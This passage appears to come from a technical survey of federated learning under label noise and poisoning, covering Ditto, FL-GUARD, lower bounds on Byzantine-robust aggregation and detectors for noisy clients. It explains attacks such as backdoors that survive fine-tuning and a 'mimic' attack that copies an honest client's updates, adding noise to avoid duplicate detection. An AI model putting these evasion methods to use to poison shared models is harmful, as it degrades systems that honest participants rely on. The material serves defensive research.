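On poisoned FEMNIST, Ditto gained 4.0 percentage points over the global model, while plain fine-tuning gained only 0.7. On poisoned CelebA, both gained 18.3 points. Most of that gain came from moving away from the corrupted global model, since a client that trained alone reached 68.2% accuracy. With 80% of CelebA clients poisoned, the global model had largely learned the flipped labels, and its accuracy was only 22.8%. Fine-tuning raised this to 69.1%, about one point higher than training alone.

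The Ditto figures in the table use the best single $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues chose knowing which clients were benign. When each client chose its own $\lambda$ on local validation data, Ditto reached 76.2% on poisoned FEMNIST and 71.4% on poisoned CelebA, where plain fine-tuning did slightly better.

A robust aggregation rule can sometimes do as well without personal models. On poisoned FEMNIST, Multi-Krum reached 75.9%, though the server supplied it with the expected number of attackers. On CelebA with 20% of clients poisoned, it reached 88.2%, ahead of Ditto's 82.8%, and combining the two gave 87.5%. The combination helped most when 80% of CelebA clients sent random updates. Multi-Krum alone reached 61.7%, Ditto alone 70.8%, and both together 88.5%.

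Personal models gained far more when clients' data differed strongly. In a version of FEMNIST where each client held only five of the 62 classes and half of the clients were poisoned, the global model reached 58.5% accuracy and a purely local one 93.7%. Plain fine-tuning and Ditto both reached 95.9%. Part of the gap between the global and personal models exists because a personal model has the easier task of distinguishing only its client's five classes.

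These figures exclude the poisoned clients' own models, so they are evidence that fine-tuning protects honest clients from other clients' bad labels, but not that it helps a client whose own labels are wrong.

### Adapting only when the global model fails

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy, so *FL-GUARD* (Lin, Shou and colleagues, 2024) begins it only after most clients appear to gain nothing from the global model. Before federated training, each client trains a private model and records its accuracy on local test data. In every round, each participating client measures the global model's accuracy on one batch of training data, subtracts the private model's accuracy, and reports the difference. The server takes the median of these differences, so that a few false reports have little effect, and averages the medians over the last 50 rounds. If this average is negative in more than a set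 number of rounds (50 in the CIFAR-10 experiments), clients start to train personal models alongside the global one.

The personal models resemble Ditto's, but $\lambda$ adjusts itself during training. The client computes

$$\lambda = S\big(F_k(v_k) - F_k(w_k)\big)\cdot S(g_k), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $w_k$ is its copy of the global model from the current round. The number $g_k$ is positive if a small step from $v_k$ towards $w_k$ would also reduce the local loss. Suppose $g_k = 0$. If the two models have the same loss, $\lambda$ is 0.25. If the personal model has a loss of 0.2 and the copy of the global model has a loss of 1.86, $\lambda$ falls to 0.08, so a poor global model has little influence.

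Lin and colleagues compared methods under difficult and favourable conditions. The difficult runs combined uneven data, 30% of clients with flipped labels, and noise that the server added for privacy. The favourable runs had evenly spread data and no attackers. The table gives average percentage accuracy on clients' own test data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, difficult | CIFAR-10, favourable | Shakespeare, difficult | Shakespeare, favourable |
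|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private model | 72.5 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| FedAvg | 48.3 | 80.3 | 33.7 | 58.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.9 | 73.5 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| Ditto | 85.2 | 78.2 | 52.8 | 57.1 |
| FL-GUARD, adapting throughout | 85.5 | 77.5 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| FL-GUARD, adapting when needed | 84.9 | 80.3 | 54.0 | 58.2 |

Under difficult conditions, every form of adaptation beat both FedAvg and the private models by a wide margin, with only small differences between the forms. Under favourable conditions, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on Shakespeare. FL-GUARD avoided this drop because it never started adapting and kept using the global model.

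Protection against poisoning accounts for only part of FL-GUARD's gain over FedAvg. With CIFAR-10 data split unevenly across clients and no attackers, FL-GUARD reached 86.4% accuracy and FedAvg reached 74.2%. The 12-point difference came from adapting to local data.

The median reflects the typical client, so one hospital with rare patients will not trigger adaptation if the global model works well elsewhere. Lin and colleagues let such a client start adapting on its own when its estimated gain stays negative, but they did not test this. A negative estimated gain also doesn't reveal its cause. A client with swapped label codes has a private model that predicts the swapped codes well, so its estimated gain is negative and it starts adapting to its own errors.

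### Learning the client's own errors

The calculation in the one-parameter example would be the same if B were a labelling error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the personal model would still give B a probability of 0.70, so the client's users would get a wrong answer where the global model would have given the right one.

Cheng and colleagues quantify the effect of random noise in their regression model. Let $\gamma$ be the number of parameters divided by the number of local examples, with $\gamma > 1$. Let $r^2$ be the squared distance between the client's true parameters and the centre shared by all clients, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance in its labels. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, fine-tuning until the model fits the local data exactly gives an expected error on new inputs of

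$$r^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1}.$$

The first term is the part of the client's difference from the centre that its few examples do not determine. The second is the noise the model has learned. A global model at the centre has error $r^2$, so fine-tuning to convergence helps only if $\sigma^2 < r^2(\gamma-1)/\gamma$.

With $\gamma = 2$ and $r^2 = 1$, the global model's error is 1. Fine-tuning to convergence lowers the error to 0.70 if the noise variance is 0.2, but raises it to 1.50 if the noise variance is 1.

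A penalty like Ditto's prevents most of this damage. Cheng and colleagues find that the best value of $\lambda$ is $\sigma^2\gamma/r^2$, which is 0.4 for the less noisy client and 2 for the noisier one. With these values, the clients' errors are 0.62 and 0.78, both lower than with the global model. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that simple fine-tuning of this kind performs as well as more complex personalisation methods, and their experiments on images and text support this.

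A client with noisy labels should stay closer to the global model, while a client with unusual but correct labels should move away from it, even though both may start with the same high loss. If a client mistakes its label noise for a real difference, it will choose too small a $\lambda$.

Label noise causes similar trouble when each group of clients shares a model. In a common version, each client tries several models and joins the group whose model has the lowest loss on the client's data. *RCC-PFL* (2025) calls the assumption of high-quality labels overly optimistic and argues against choosing groups by loss. The ten-class model from the earlier calculation has a loss of 0.105 on correct labels and 4.50 on wrong ones, while a model that guesses has a loss of 2.30. Once more than half of a client's labels are wrong, the guessing model has the lower average loss and the client joins the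 wrong group.

*FB-NLL* (2026) instead proposes grouping clients by features, and describes this grouping as robust to label noise. It still treats noisy labels as a separate problem, because fine-tuning on bad labels is unsafe even for a client in the right group.

### Small datasets and the choice of $\lambda$

A client with little data can overfit even when all its labels are right. On clean FEMNIST, purely local training was 17.6 percentage points less accurate than the global model. The best $\lambda$ also depends heavily on the data and the attack. In Li and colleagues' experiments on ordinary FEMNIST with 20% of clients poisoned, accuracy was 70.9% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 80.3% with $\lambda = 1$. On the version with five classes per client, when 80% of clients sent random updates, accuracy was 94.4% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 42.3% with $\lambda = 1$.

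Each client chose $\lambda$ by trying three values on validation data, which made up 8% of its examples. A client with 100 examples had eight for validation, so a single example changed the measured accuracy by 12.5 points. Clients with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed value instead. Li and colleagues also assumed that clients knew whether an attack was strong, which determined the values they could try. Accuracy was at most 4.3 points lower than with the best single value on any of five datasets, but the benign clients had clean validation labels.

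Noisy validation labels make the choice harder. Suppose two models are right on 90% and 80% of a client's examples, and 40% of the recorded labels are random errors among ten classes. Measured against those labels, the difference shrinks from 10 points to about 5.6, which is too small to detect reliably with eight examples. Systematic errors are worse because they favour the wrong model. If a client has swapped two label codes in both its training and validation data, a small $\lambda$ lets the personal model learn the swap and get a better validation score. The client needs some independently checked labels to notice the mistake.

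### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work. An honest client's data are unlikely to contain the trigger that activates a backdoor, so training to reduce its local loss does little to remove the behaviour.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested four kinds of backdoor against six personalisation methods in 600 experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. One malicious client took part in every tenth round and could alter only its own data. Methods that share the whole model, including plain fine-tuning and Ditto, gave no protection. Methods that keep part of the model local did much better, and one that gives each client its own final layer reduced the attacks' success rate to below 10%. The personal models that depended most on the global model were the most vulnerable.

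More recent work also cautions against treating personalisation as a defence. *DCInject* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken some backdoors, because the model forgets part of what it learned earlier, but that others survive. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe backdoors that remain effective after the attackers stop taking part, so excluding a malicious client late in training may not remove its backdoor.

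Qin and colleagues propose that each client replace the final layer of its finished model with a new one trained on its own data, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. This made backdoors much less effective in their tests, and it takes less computation than fine-tuning the whole model. But the new layer starts from random values and learns only from the client's labels, so a client with few examples or many labelling errors may get a less accurate model than the one it received.

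## Whether honest outliers can be told from attackers in principle

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that a server cannot always tell an honest outlier from an attacker by what the clients send, and calculates the minimum error this causes.

### Two cases that look the same to the server

Suppose ten clients estimate a single number $w$, such as the extra days patients need to recover from an operation. Client $k$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - c_k)^2$, which is lowest at its local average $c_k$. Clients 1 and 2 report an average of 4 and the other eight report 0. The server knows that two clients are Byzantine but not which two.

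Clients 1 and 2 may be honest hospitals with unusual patients, while clients 9 and 10 are attackers who imitate the majority. The server should then minimise the average loss of clients 1 to 8, which is lowest at $w = 1$. Or clients 1 and 2 may be attackers who invented their figures. The honest clients are then 3 to 10, and their average loss is lowest at $w = 0$.

The server receives the same ten loss functions either way, so it has no basis for giving different answers. The table shows how far the honest clients' average loss would be above its minimum.

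| Server's choice | Excess loss if clients 1 and 2 are honest | Excess loss if they are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude clients 1 and 2 ($w = 0$) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average all ten ($w = 0.8$) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Compromise ($w = 0.5$) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

No value of $w$ brings both figures below 0.125. More rounds of training would not help, because the server in this example already has the exact form of every loss function.

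*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simpler version of the proof in which one of the two cases has no attackers. A server that has to allow for attackers faces the same dilemma even when every client is honest.

### How much honest clients may differ

If clients 1 and 2 had reported 400 instead of 4, the compromise would have an excess loss of 1,250. Any guarantee therefore needs a limit on how much honest clients can differ. Allouah and colleagues use a condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest clients, $H$ their number and $F_{\mathcal{H}}$ their average loss. The condition requires, for every model $w$,

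$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla F_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \rVert^2.$$

The left side is the variance of the honest clients' gradients, meaning their average squared distance from the mean gradient. $G$ limits the disagreement at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from there. In the example, if clients 1 to 8 are honest, two of them have the gradient $w - 4$ and six have the gradient $w$. The variance is 3 for every $w$, so $G^2 = 3$ and $B = 0$.

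Most earlier proofs assumed $B = 0$, an assumption that fails even for simple regression. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two clients, one with the loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ and the other with a constant loss because its data contain no information about $w$. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, with a variance of $w^2/4$, so no fixed $G$ is large enough for every $w$. The squared mean gradient is also $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

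### The breakdown point and the error bound

Let $K_a$ of the $K$ clients be Byzantine. Let $\mu$ be the least curvature of the honest clients' average loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{K_a}{K} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{K_a\,G^2}{K-(2+B^2)K_a}.$$

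The fraction $1/(2+B^2)$ is the breakdown point. Once the Byzantine share reaches it, no method can guarantee any limit on the error. Below it, for every method there is some problem that meets the condition and on which the excess loss is at least the bound. In the ten-client example, with $\mu = 1$, the bound is $\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{2 \times 3}{10-4} = 0.125$, which equals the excess loss of the best compromise.

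With $B = 0$ the breakdown point is one half, so an honest majority is enough. It is lower when $B$ is positive because some honest clients may have no data that bear on the disputed parameter. Suppose 99 hospitals train a model and $w$ is the weight it gives to a certain blood test. A large value $z$ best fits the data of 33 hospitals, zero best fits the data of another 33, and the remaining 33 never perform the test, so their loss does not depend on $w$.

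Either of the two groups that disagree could be attackers. The best value for the honest clients is $z$ if the hospitals favouring $z$ are honest, and zero if they are not. Two thirds of all the hospitals are honest, but only half of the hospitals with data on the test are. Like the two clients in the regression example, the honest hospitals satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ however large $z$ is, so the unavoidable error has no upper limit.

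The same reasoning gives the breakdown point for any $B$. If a share $p$ of the honest clients have the same gradient $g$ and the others have gradient zero, the mean gradient is $pg$ and the variance is $p(1-p)\lVert g \rVert^2$, so the ratio of the variance to the squared mean is $(1-p)/p$. If there are as many honest clients with gradient $g$ as attackers, then $p = K_a/(K-K_a)$ and the ratio is $(K-2K_a)/K_a$. The condition holds when this ratio is at most $B^2$, which means $K_a/K$ is at least $1/(2+B^2)$.

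For 100 clients and $B = 1$, the breakdown point is one third and the bounds are as follows.

| Byzantine clients | Least excess loss a method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 10 | $G^2/(56\mu)$ |
| 20 | $G^2/(16\mu)$ |
| 30 | $3G^2/(8\mu)$ |
| 33 | $33G^2/(8\mu)$ |
| 34 | no guarantee possible |

Increasing the number of Byzantine clients from 10 to 30 makes the bound 21 times as large, but would make it only six times as large if $B = 0$.

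These formulas apply only to strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. For neural networks, Allouah and colleagues give a bound on the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss at the final model. This bound is the same fraction multiplied by $\frac{1}{4}$ instead of $\frac{1}{8\mu}$.

### How close robust aggregation comes to the limit

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that no aggregation rule can guarantee an estimate of the honest updates' mean with a squared error below $K_a/(K-2K_a)$ times the variance of those updates. In the ten-client example, this factor is one third.

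Any rule with a guarantee of this form must output 0 in that example, because the eight matching clients might be the honest ones, in which case the variance is zero and the guarantee allows no error. If clients 1 and 2 are honest, the true mean is 1 and the squared error is 1, a third of the variance of 3. A rule can therefore have the best possible guarantee and still ignore both outliers. When they are honest, the excess loss is 0.5, four times the minimum that the theorem allows.

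*Fixing by Mixing* also proposes nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule such as the median, the server replaces each update with the average of the $K-K_a$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the example, this moves the two unusual values from 4 to 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the median is still 0. Mixing brings several existing rules to within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, though not all the way up to the breakdown point.

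In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues tested four rules with mixing on the MNIST digits. Each of ten honest clients held a single digit class, and one to nine Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. All four rules failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. This fits the theorem, which puts the breakdown point at a quarter for $B^2 = 2$. However, the failure of four rules under one attack does not show that every rule would fail.

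In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (February 2026), Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx similarly state that a server cannot distinguish Byzantine clients from honest ones with outlying losses. They treat the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient, whose error has a fixed part and a part that grows with the true gradient. Ordinary gradient descent with such gradients reaches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

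That factor can be large. For a rule that limits the influence of distant updates, the guarantee requires $2K_aB^2/(K-3K_a)$ to be less than one. With 100 clients and $B = 1$, it covers at most 19 Byzantine clients, while the theorem allows 33. With ten Byzantine clients, the guaranteed excess loss is $0.4\,G^2/\mu$, about 22 times the lower bound.

Gaucher and colleagues also find that, when clients send exact gradients, the server can reach this error without knowing which client sent which update. Tracking each client over many rounds could therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. But when clients compute gradients on random batches of data, as they usually do, the server needs each client's history to reach the optimal error.

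### An attack that copies an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this difficulty into a practical attack, which they call mimic. All the attackers send exact copies of the same honest client's update. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content without also rejecting the original. The copied client gains influence, and the global model learns less from the other clients.

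The attackers choose a target by watching the honest clients' updates for about one pass through the data and finding the direction in which the updates vary most. They then copy a client whose updates lie far along that direction. The attack assumes that they can see other clients' updates, which an ordinary participant cannot.

With 20 honest clients and five attackers, the mimic attack raises the copied client's weight in a plain average from 5% to 24%. The effect on Krum can be much larger, because Krum favours updates with close neighbours. If all the honest updates are one unit apart, an ordinary honest client's squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours add up to 18. The copied client has five neighbours at distance zero, so its total is 13 and Krum always selects its update.

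Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with these numbers of clients. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Aggregation rule | Clients with similar data | Data sorted by digit | Data sorted by digit, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
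| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

When clients had similar data, attackers who copied one of them did little harm. When each client held only one or two digits, the two medians and Krum did much worse than the plain average. These rules can underweight minority clients even without an attack, and the mimic attack exploits this weakness.

Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far any single update can move it. It did well here, but the operator has to choose the limit. Bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, randomly groups the updates, here in pairs, and averages each group before applying the rule. The group averages are more alike than the original updates, so the rule leaves out fewer clients. But five attackers among 25 clients can affect five of the 13 groups, which raises their share from 20% to 38%.

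A server could detect six identical updates and count them once. Attackers could avoid this by adding a little random variation to each copy. The copies could then pass for updates from six hospitals with similar patients.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers clients that can send any update, and its bound need not hold for weaker attackers who can only change labels. The bound applies to the error of the final model, not to the server's ability to detect a particular attack. The server can easily spot a client that multiplies its update by a thousand, but it is harder to spot attackers whose updates stay within the range that honest clients might produce.

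A few such attackers need not do much harm. With one Byzantine client among 100 and $B = 1$, the lower bound is only $G^2/(776\mu)$. But this bound is on an average over all the honest clients, and an excluded outlier can fare much worse than the average. In the ten-client example, if clients 1 and 2 are honest, excluding them raises their loss from 4.5 to 8 each, while the loss of each of the other six honest clients falls from 0.5 to 0.

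The theorem also does not separate noise from erroneous data. Under its definition, a client is honest if it follows the protocol, whatever the quality of its data. A hospital that has accidentally swapped two label codes and trains as instructed can therefore count as honest, and its loss is then part of the average that the server tries to minimise. If the operator counts the hospital as Byzantine instead, the server has a different average to minimise. Someone has to decide which average is the right target before applying the theorem.

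The error bound is zero when $G = 0$, as happens when one model can fit every honest client perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the true optimum despite attackers, if $B$ and the share of attackers are small enough. They argue that this is realistic for large neural networks, and in their MNIST experiments $B^2$ fell as the network got wider.

A larger network does not help if the same input has different correct labels on different clients. In the earlier example with labels A and B, the gradients with respect to the log-odds at the best shared model are $-0.1$ for the nine clients that use A and $0.9$ for the tenth, so $G^2$ is at least 0.09 for a network of any size. An attacker who falsely gives the input label B would send the same update as the honest tenth client.

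The problem changes when the server has information beyond the clients' messages. Karimireddy and colleagues note that methods exist to overcome heterogeneity when the server holds the whole training set, as when a company trains its own model on rented machines. In federated learning the server does not hold this data, and *Fixing by Mixing* points out that the server also has no update of its own that it knows is reliable.

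Trusted data can partly fill this gap, but only if they include patients like those of clients 1 and 2. Gaucher and colleagues let the server use an approximation of the global loss that needs to match the true loss only in curvature, not in the position of its minimum. This approximation speeds up training but does not identify attackers.

An operator may also know things about a client that its updates don't contain. If an inspector has visited the first two hospitals and confirmed that they treat unusual patients, the operator can rule out the case in which they are attackers.

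The proof also assumes that one model has to serve every honest client, a requirement that local fine-tuning removes.

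## Which measurements separate noise, errors, rare data and poisoning in practice

The impossibility proof concerns attackers who imitate honest clients. Random noise and software faults involve no such imitation, so a server may still be able to recognise them. Researchers have proposed several measurements for this, but most of their experiments include only one or two of the four causes of high loss. A measurement that distinguishes noisy clients from clean ones may also flag a client with rare data.

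### Gradient norms in the first round

In 2024, *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* introduced FedNS, a method for clients whose inputs contain accidental noise. For each small batch in the first round, a client computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights and sums the absolute values (the L1 norm). The server then uses k-means clustering on these norms to split the clients into two groups, and treats the group with the *larger* gradients as clean.

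This is surprising, because one might expect badly fitted data to produce larger gradients. The formula for the last layer suggests an explanation. For one image, let $h$ be the features that enter the layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ a vector with a one for the recorded class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is $(p-y)h^\top$, and its L1 norm is

$$\lVert p-y\rVert_1\,\lVert h\rVert_1 = 2(1-p_y)\,\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

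where $p_y$ is the probability of the recorded class. Blur and low contrast remove edges and textures, so they may weaken the features more than they increase the error. Suppose a sharp image has $p_y = 0.3$ and features that add up to 100, while a blurred one has $p_y = 0.1$ and features that add up to 60. The blurred image has the higher loss, 2.30 against 1.20, but the smaller gradient norm, 108 against 140.

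A wrong label increases the error without changing the features, so it makes the gradient for that example larger. Over a batch, the gradients from random label errors partly cancel, which can make the average gradient smaller. The gradients from a consistent swap of two label codes do not cancel like this. FedNS might therefore put a client with wrong labels in either group.

The detection test had 20 clients with evenly spread data, 15 of which held only distorted images. With batches of 16 or 32 images, FedNS classified all 20 clients correctly on both CIFAR-10 and Path-MNIST, a set of biomedical images. With single images, it classified 85% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 75% on Path-MNIST, the same accuracy as calling every client noisy.

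For other causes, the paper reports only the accuracy of the global model. FedNS raised it by 1.3 to 9.4 percentage points on images with human labelling errors. It also helped when black rectangles or artificial patterns replaced the images but the labels stayed the same, as if a camera had failed. These gains do not show how FedNS grouped the clients. The tests with unevenly spread data do not show this either, so the rate at which FedNS mistakes rare data for noise is unknown.

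K-means forms two groups even when every client is clean, so it can flag clean clients as noisy. FedNS limits the harm from such mistakes by giving suspected clients less weight instead of excluding them. In a test on evenly spread CIFAR-10 data where the suspected clients really were noisy, reducing their weight still gave higher accuracy than excluding them (88.7% against 82.8%).

### Losses for each class

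A client's average loss depends partly on which classes it holds. Suppose the model has a loss of 1.0 on cats and 0.2 on lorries. A client with 90% cats and 10% lorries then has an average loss of 0.92, and a client with the opposite mix has 0.28, although both have clean data. *FedNDA* (Kieu, Fonbonne and colleagues, 2025) removes this effect by having each client report a separate loss for each class.

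The clients train with FedAvg for 15 rounds on CIFAR-10 and then send their lists of losses to the server. The server fits two bell-shaped clusters to these lists. It labels the clients in the more spread-out cluster as noisy, because clean clients tend to have similar losses.

The experiments used 20 clients, and noisy clients had wrong labels on 30% to 70% of their examples. FedNDA classified every client correctly when 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of them were noisy. When all were noisy, its detection accuracy was 71.43%. Kieu and colleagues do not explain this figure, which must be an average over runs or some other measure, because a single run with 20 clients can only give a multiple of 5%. The clients held moderately uneven mixes of classes, so the test also shows that this kind of heterogeneity need not cause false alarms. The test included no faulty inputs, unusual images or attackers.

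An operator could also compare a client's loss across classes for clues to the cause. The earlier ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9. If 40% of a client's labels are random errors, the loss is 1.86 on every class. If the client has swapped the codes for cats and dogs, the loss is 4.50 on those two classes and 0.105 on the other eight. A hospital with unusual images of one disease would have a high loss on that disease alone. However, a client that correctly uses two labels the other way round from everyone else has the same pattern as one with swapped codes.

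FedNDA's rule for choosing the noisy cluster could fail when many clients share a fault. Phones with the same faulty software update may have almost identical losses, as may attackers who all swap the same labels. Either group would form a tight cluster, which FedNDA would label clean, while honest clients with varied data would form the looser cluster and be labeled noisy.

After FedNDA finds the noisy clients, it estimates how noisy each one is by comparing its loss on each class with the average for clean clients. The comparison uses the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one histogram into another. As Kieu and colleagues write the formula, it works only if the two sets of losses have the same total, and they do not describe how they handle unequal totals. If the server rescaled the losses to make the totals equal, a client with three times the normal loss on every class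 would get a distance of zero. Random errors spread evenly over the classes could produce uniformly higher losses like these. The estimates closely matched the true error rates, but only after Kieu and colleagues rescaled the estimates to the known range of those rates.

### Changes in loss over rounds

The loss trend method of Bhaskar and colleagues, from January 2026, flags clients whose reported training loss $\ell_t$ jumps, or stalls while still high. It measures the change from one round to the next as

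$$\Delta_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A flagged client has a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, and the count restarts if the server flags it again.

Random label errors should make the loss stall. With 40% of labels wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, no model can get the average loss below

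$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{9} = 1.55$$

except by memorising individual examples. The loss of a client whose correct labels conflict with the majority's may stall too, because every round starts from a global model that predicts the majority's label.

A fault that begins during training should make a client's loss jump. If the loss rises from 0.105 to 1.86, $\Delta_t$ is about 17. If hundreds of phones show such a jump just after a software update, the operator has good reason to suspect the update. Data that have been unusual from the start would not cause a jump, so timing could help distinguish them from new faults. But an attacker who starts partway through training could produce the same jump.

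Bhaskar and colleagues tested only a client that falsified its reported losses, not any of these cases. They do not report the detection rate, the number of honest clients that the server flagged, or the thresholds that define a jump or a stall. The method also requires each client to take part repeatedly, and many phones do not.

### Distances between models in the second round

The outlier detector in *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (April 2026) compares the models that clients return after the second round. If $w_i^{(l)}$ holds the parameters of layer $l$ in client $i$'s model and there are $K$ clients, client $i$'s score is

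$$\mathrm{Div}(i) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_l \lVert w_i^{(l)} - w_j^{(l)}\rVert_2,$$

its average distance from the other models. The server repeats the two rounds of training five times and flags the clients with the top 10% of scores each time. A client counts as an outlier if the server flags it at least four times.

The main tests used vibration readings from machine bearings, with four clients and two classes, healthy and faulty.

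| Simulated cause | Change to the data | Runs in which the detector flagged the same client |
|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning | all labels flipped at one client | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupted client | all labels flipped and noise added to inputs at one client | 4 of 5 |
| Noisy labels | 30% of labels flipped at random at one client | at most 3 of 5 |
| Label skew | a different mix of classes at each client | at most 2 of 5 |
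| Feature skew | different input noise at each client | at most 2 of 5 |

The noisy-label result is close to what chance would produce. The detector flags exactly one of the four clients in each run. If it picked that client at random, some client would be flagged three or more times in 41% of five-run experiments, but all five times in only 0.4%.

The differences between the causes may reflect how severe the faults were. At the start of training, when the model gives both classes a probability of one half, flipping a share $\rho$ of the labels multiplies a client's average gradient by $1-2\rho$. With 30% of labels flipped, the client's update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.4 times its normal length, so its distance from a clean client's update is 0.6 times that normal length. With all labels flipped, the update is reversed and the distance is 2 times the normal length.

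A client that accidentally swapped its two label codes would send the same update as the poisoned client, so the detector cannot tell a fault from an attack. The experiment did not test a single client with only an input fault, because the corrupted client also had flipped labels.

In a larger network, the top 10% rule limits how many outliers the detector can find. With 100 clients, it assigns 50 flags over five runs, so at most 12 clients can receive the four flags needed for detection. If 30 clients were faulty, the detector would miss most of them.

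The same paper includes two detectors that use the data more directly. In the first, each client reports how often each class occurs in its data, and the server measures how far these frequencies are from the average. In the second, the clients project their inputs onto two directions that capture much of the variation across all clients, and each reports its average position. On the bearing data, the largest distance between two clients' positions was 0.6 with a random split, 7.4 with the corrupted client and 15.1 when every client had different input noise. In the corrupted case, only the corrupted client was far from the others.

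Together, the detectors could help show whether a problem lies in the inputs or the labels. Flipping labels does not change the inputs, so a client with ordinary inputs and a distant model probably has different labels. A client with distant inputs may have a faulty sensor or may just hold different classes. On CIFAR-10, the largest distance rose from 0.08 to 7.0 when the split between clients became very uneven, although nobody altered the images.

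### One reliability score for noisy clients and attackers

Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, test both noisy clients and attackers with a single method, FedCRF. For each client, it estimates the probabilities of three labels, which mean keeping the update at full weight, reducing it to a quarter, or excluding it. The version without trusted data starts from the score

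$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2c-d-0.5h)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the coordinate-wise median of all updates. The number $d$ is the update's distance from that median divided by the typical distance, and $h$ measures how far the update's length exceeds the typical length.

A typical client with $c=0.9$, $d=1$ and $h=0$ gets $\rho = 0.69$. An outlier with $d=2$, $h=2$ and an update at right angles to the median ($c=0$) gets $\rho = 0.05$. FedCRF converts these scores into label probabilities, then adjusts them so that clients with similar updates tend to get the same label. Before this adjustment, the expected weights are 0.57 and 0.11, so the outlier counts about a fifth as much as the typical client. FedCRF can reduce the influence of noise and attacks, but it does not distinguish between them, because the formula uses only the three measurements.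 The outlier gets this weight whether it is a noisy phone, an attacker or a hospital with rare patients.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested FedCRF on noisy clients and attackers in separate runs, so the experiments did not require it to tell them apart. When 30% of clients had noisy images, the version that uses trusted data reached 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 77.5% for FedAvg. When 20% of clients were malicious, its average accuracy over five attacks was 83.4%. They report that FedCRF reduced the influence of noisy clients and gave malicious clients much lower reliability scores. This may be enough to protect the global model, but an operator deciding whether to repair a client's data also needs to know whether the client is noisy or malicious.

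In another experiment, which comes closer to diagnosis, Kirilenko and colleagues divided 20 FEMNIST writers into four groups of five. In one version, they gave each group its own fixed rearrangement of the 62 label codes, and in another, they rotated each group's images by a different angle. They then tested how well the server could recover the groups from the clients' updates, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

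When given the number of groups, the update-based version of FedCRF found the label groups perfectly. Training a separate model for each group then gave 64.1% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for a single FedAvg model. When FedCRF had to estimate the number of groups, its index fell to 0. On the rotated groups, it scored only 0.07 even when given the number. CFL, an older method, splits clients by the similarity of their updates when training stalls. Without being given the number of groups, it scored 0.87 on the label groups and 0.53 on the rotated ones.

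The operator can thus recognise a shared label scheme from the updates, but cannot tell from them whether the scheme is a mistake or a legitimate local convention. To find out, the operator could ask one client from each group.

### Poisoning with a low loss and false reports

Backdoors can leave both loss and accuracy looking normal. In FedCRF's tests on FEMNIST, two kinds of backdoor succeeded at least 99.6% of the time against all three versions of the method. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 71.6% and 73.7%, the same as without attackers. Multi-Krum reduced the backdoors' success rates to 1.7% and 13.8%, but its accuracy was only 66% to 67%. On CIFAR-10, the version of FedCRF with trusted data limited the same two backdoors to 2.5% or less, so a defense that works on one dataset may not work on another.

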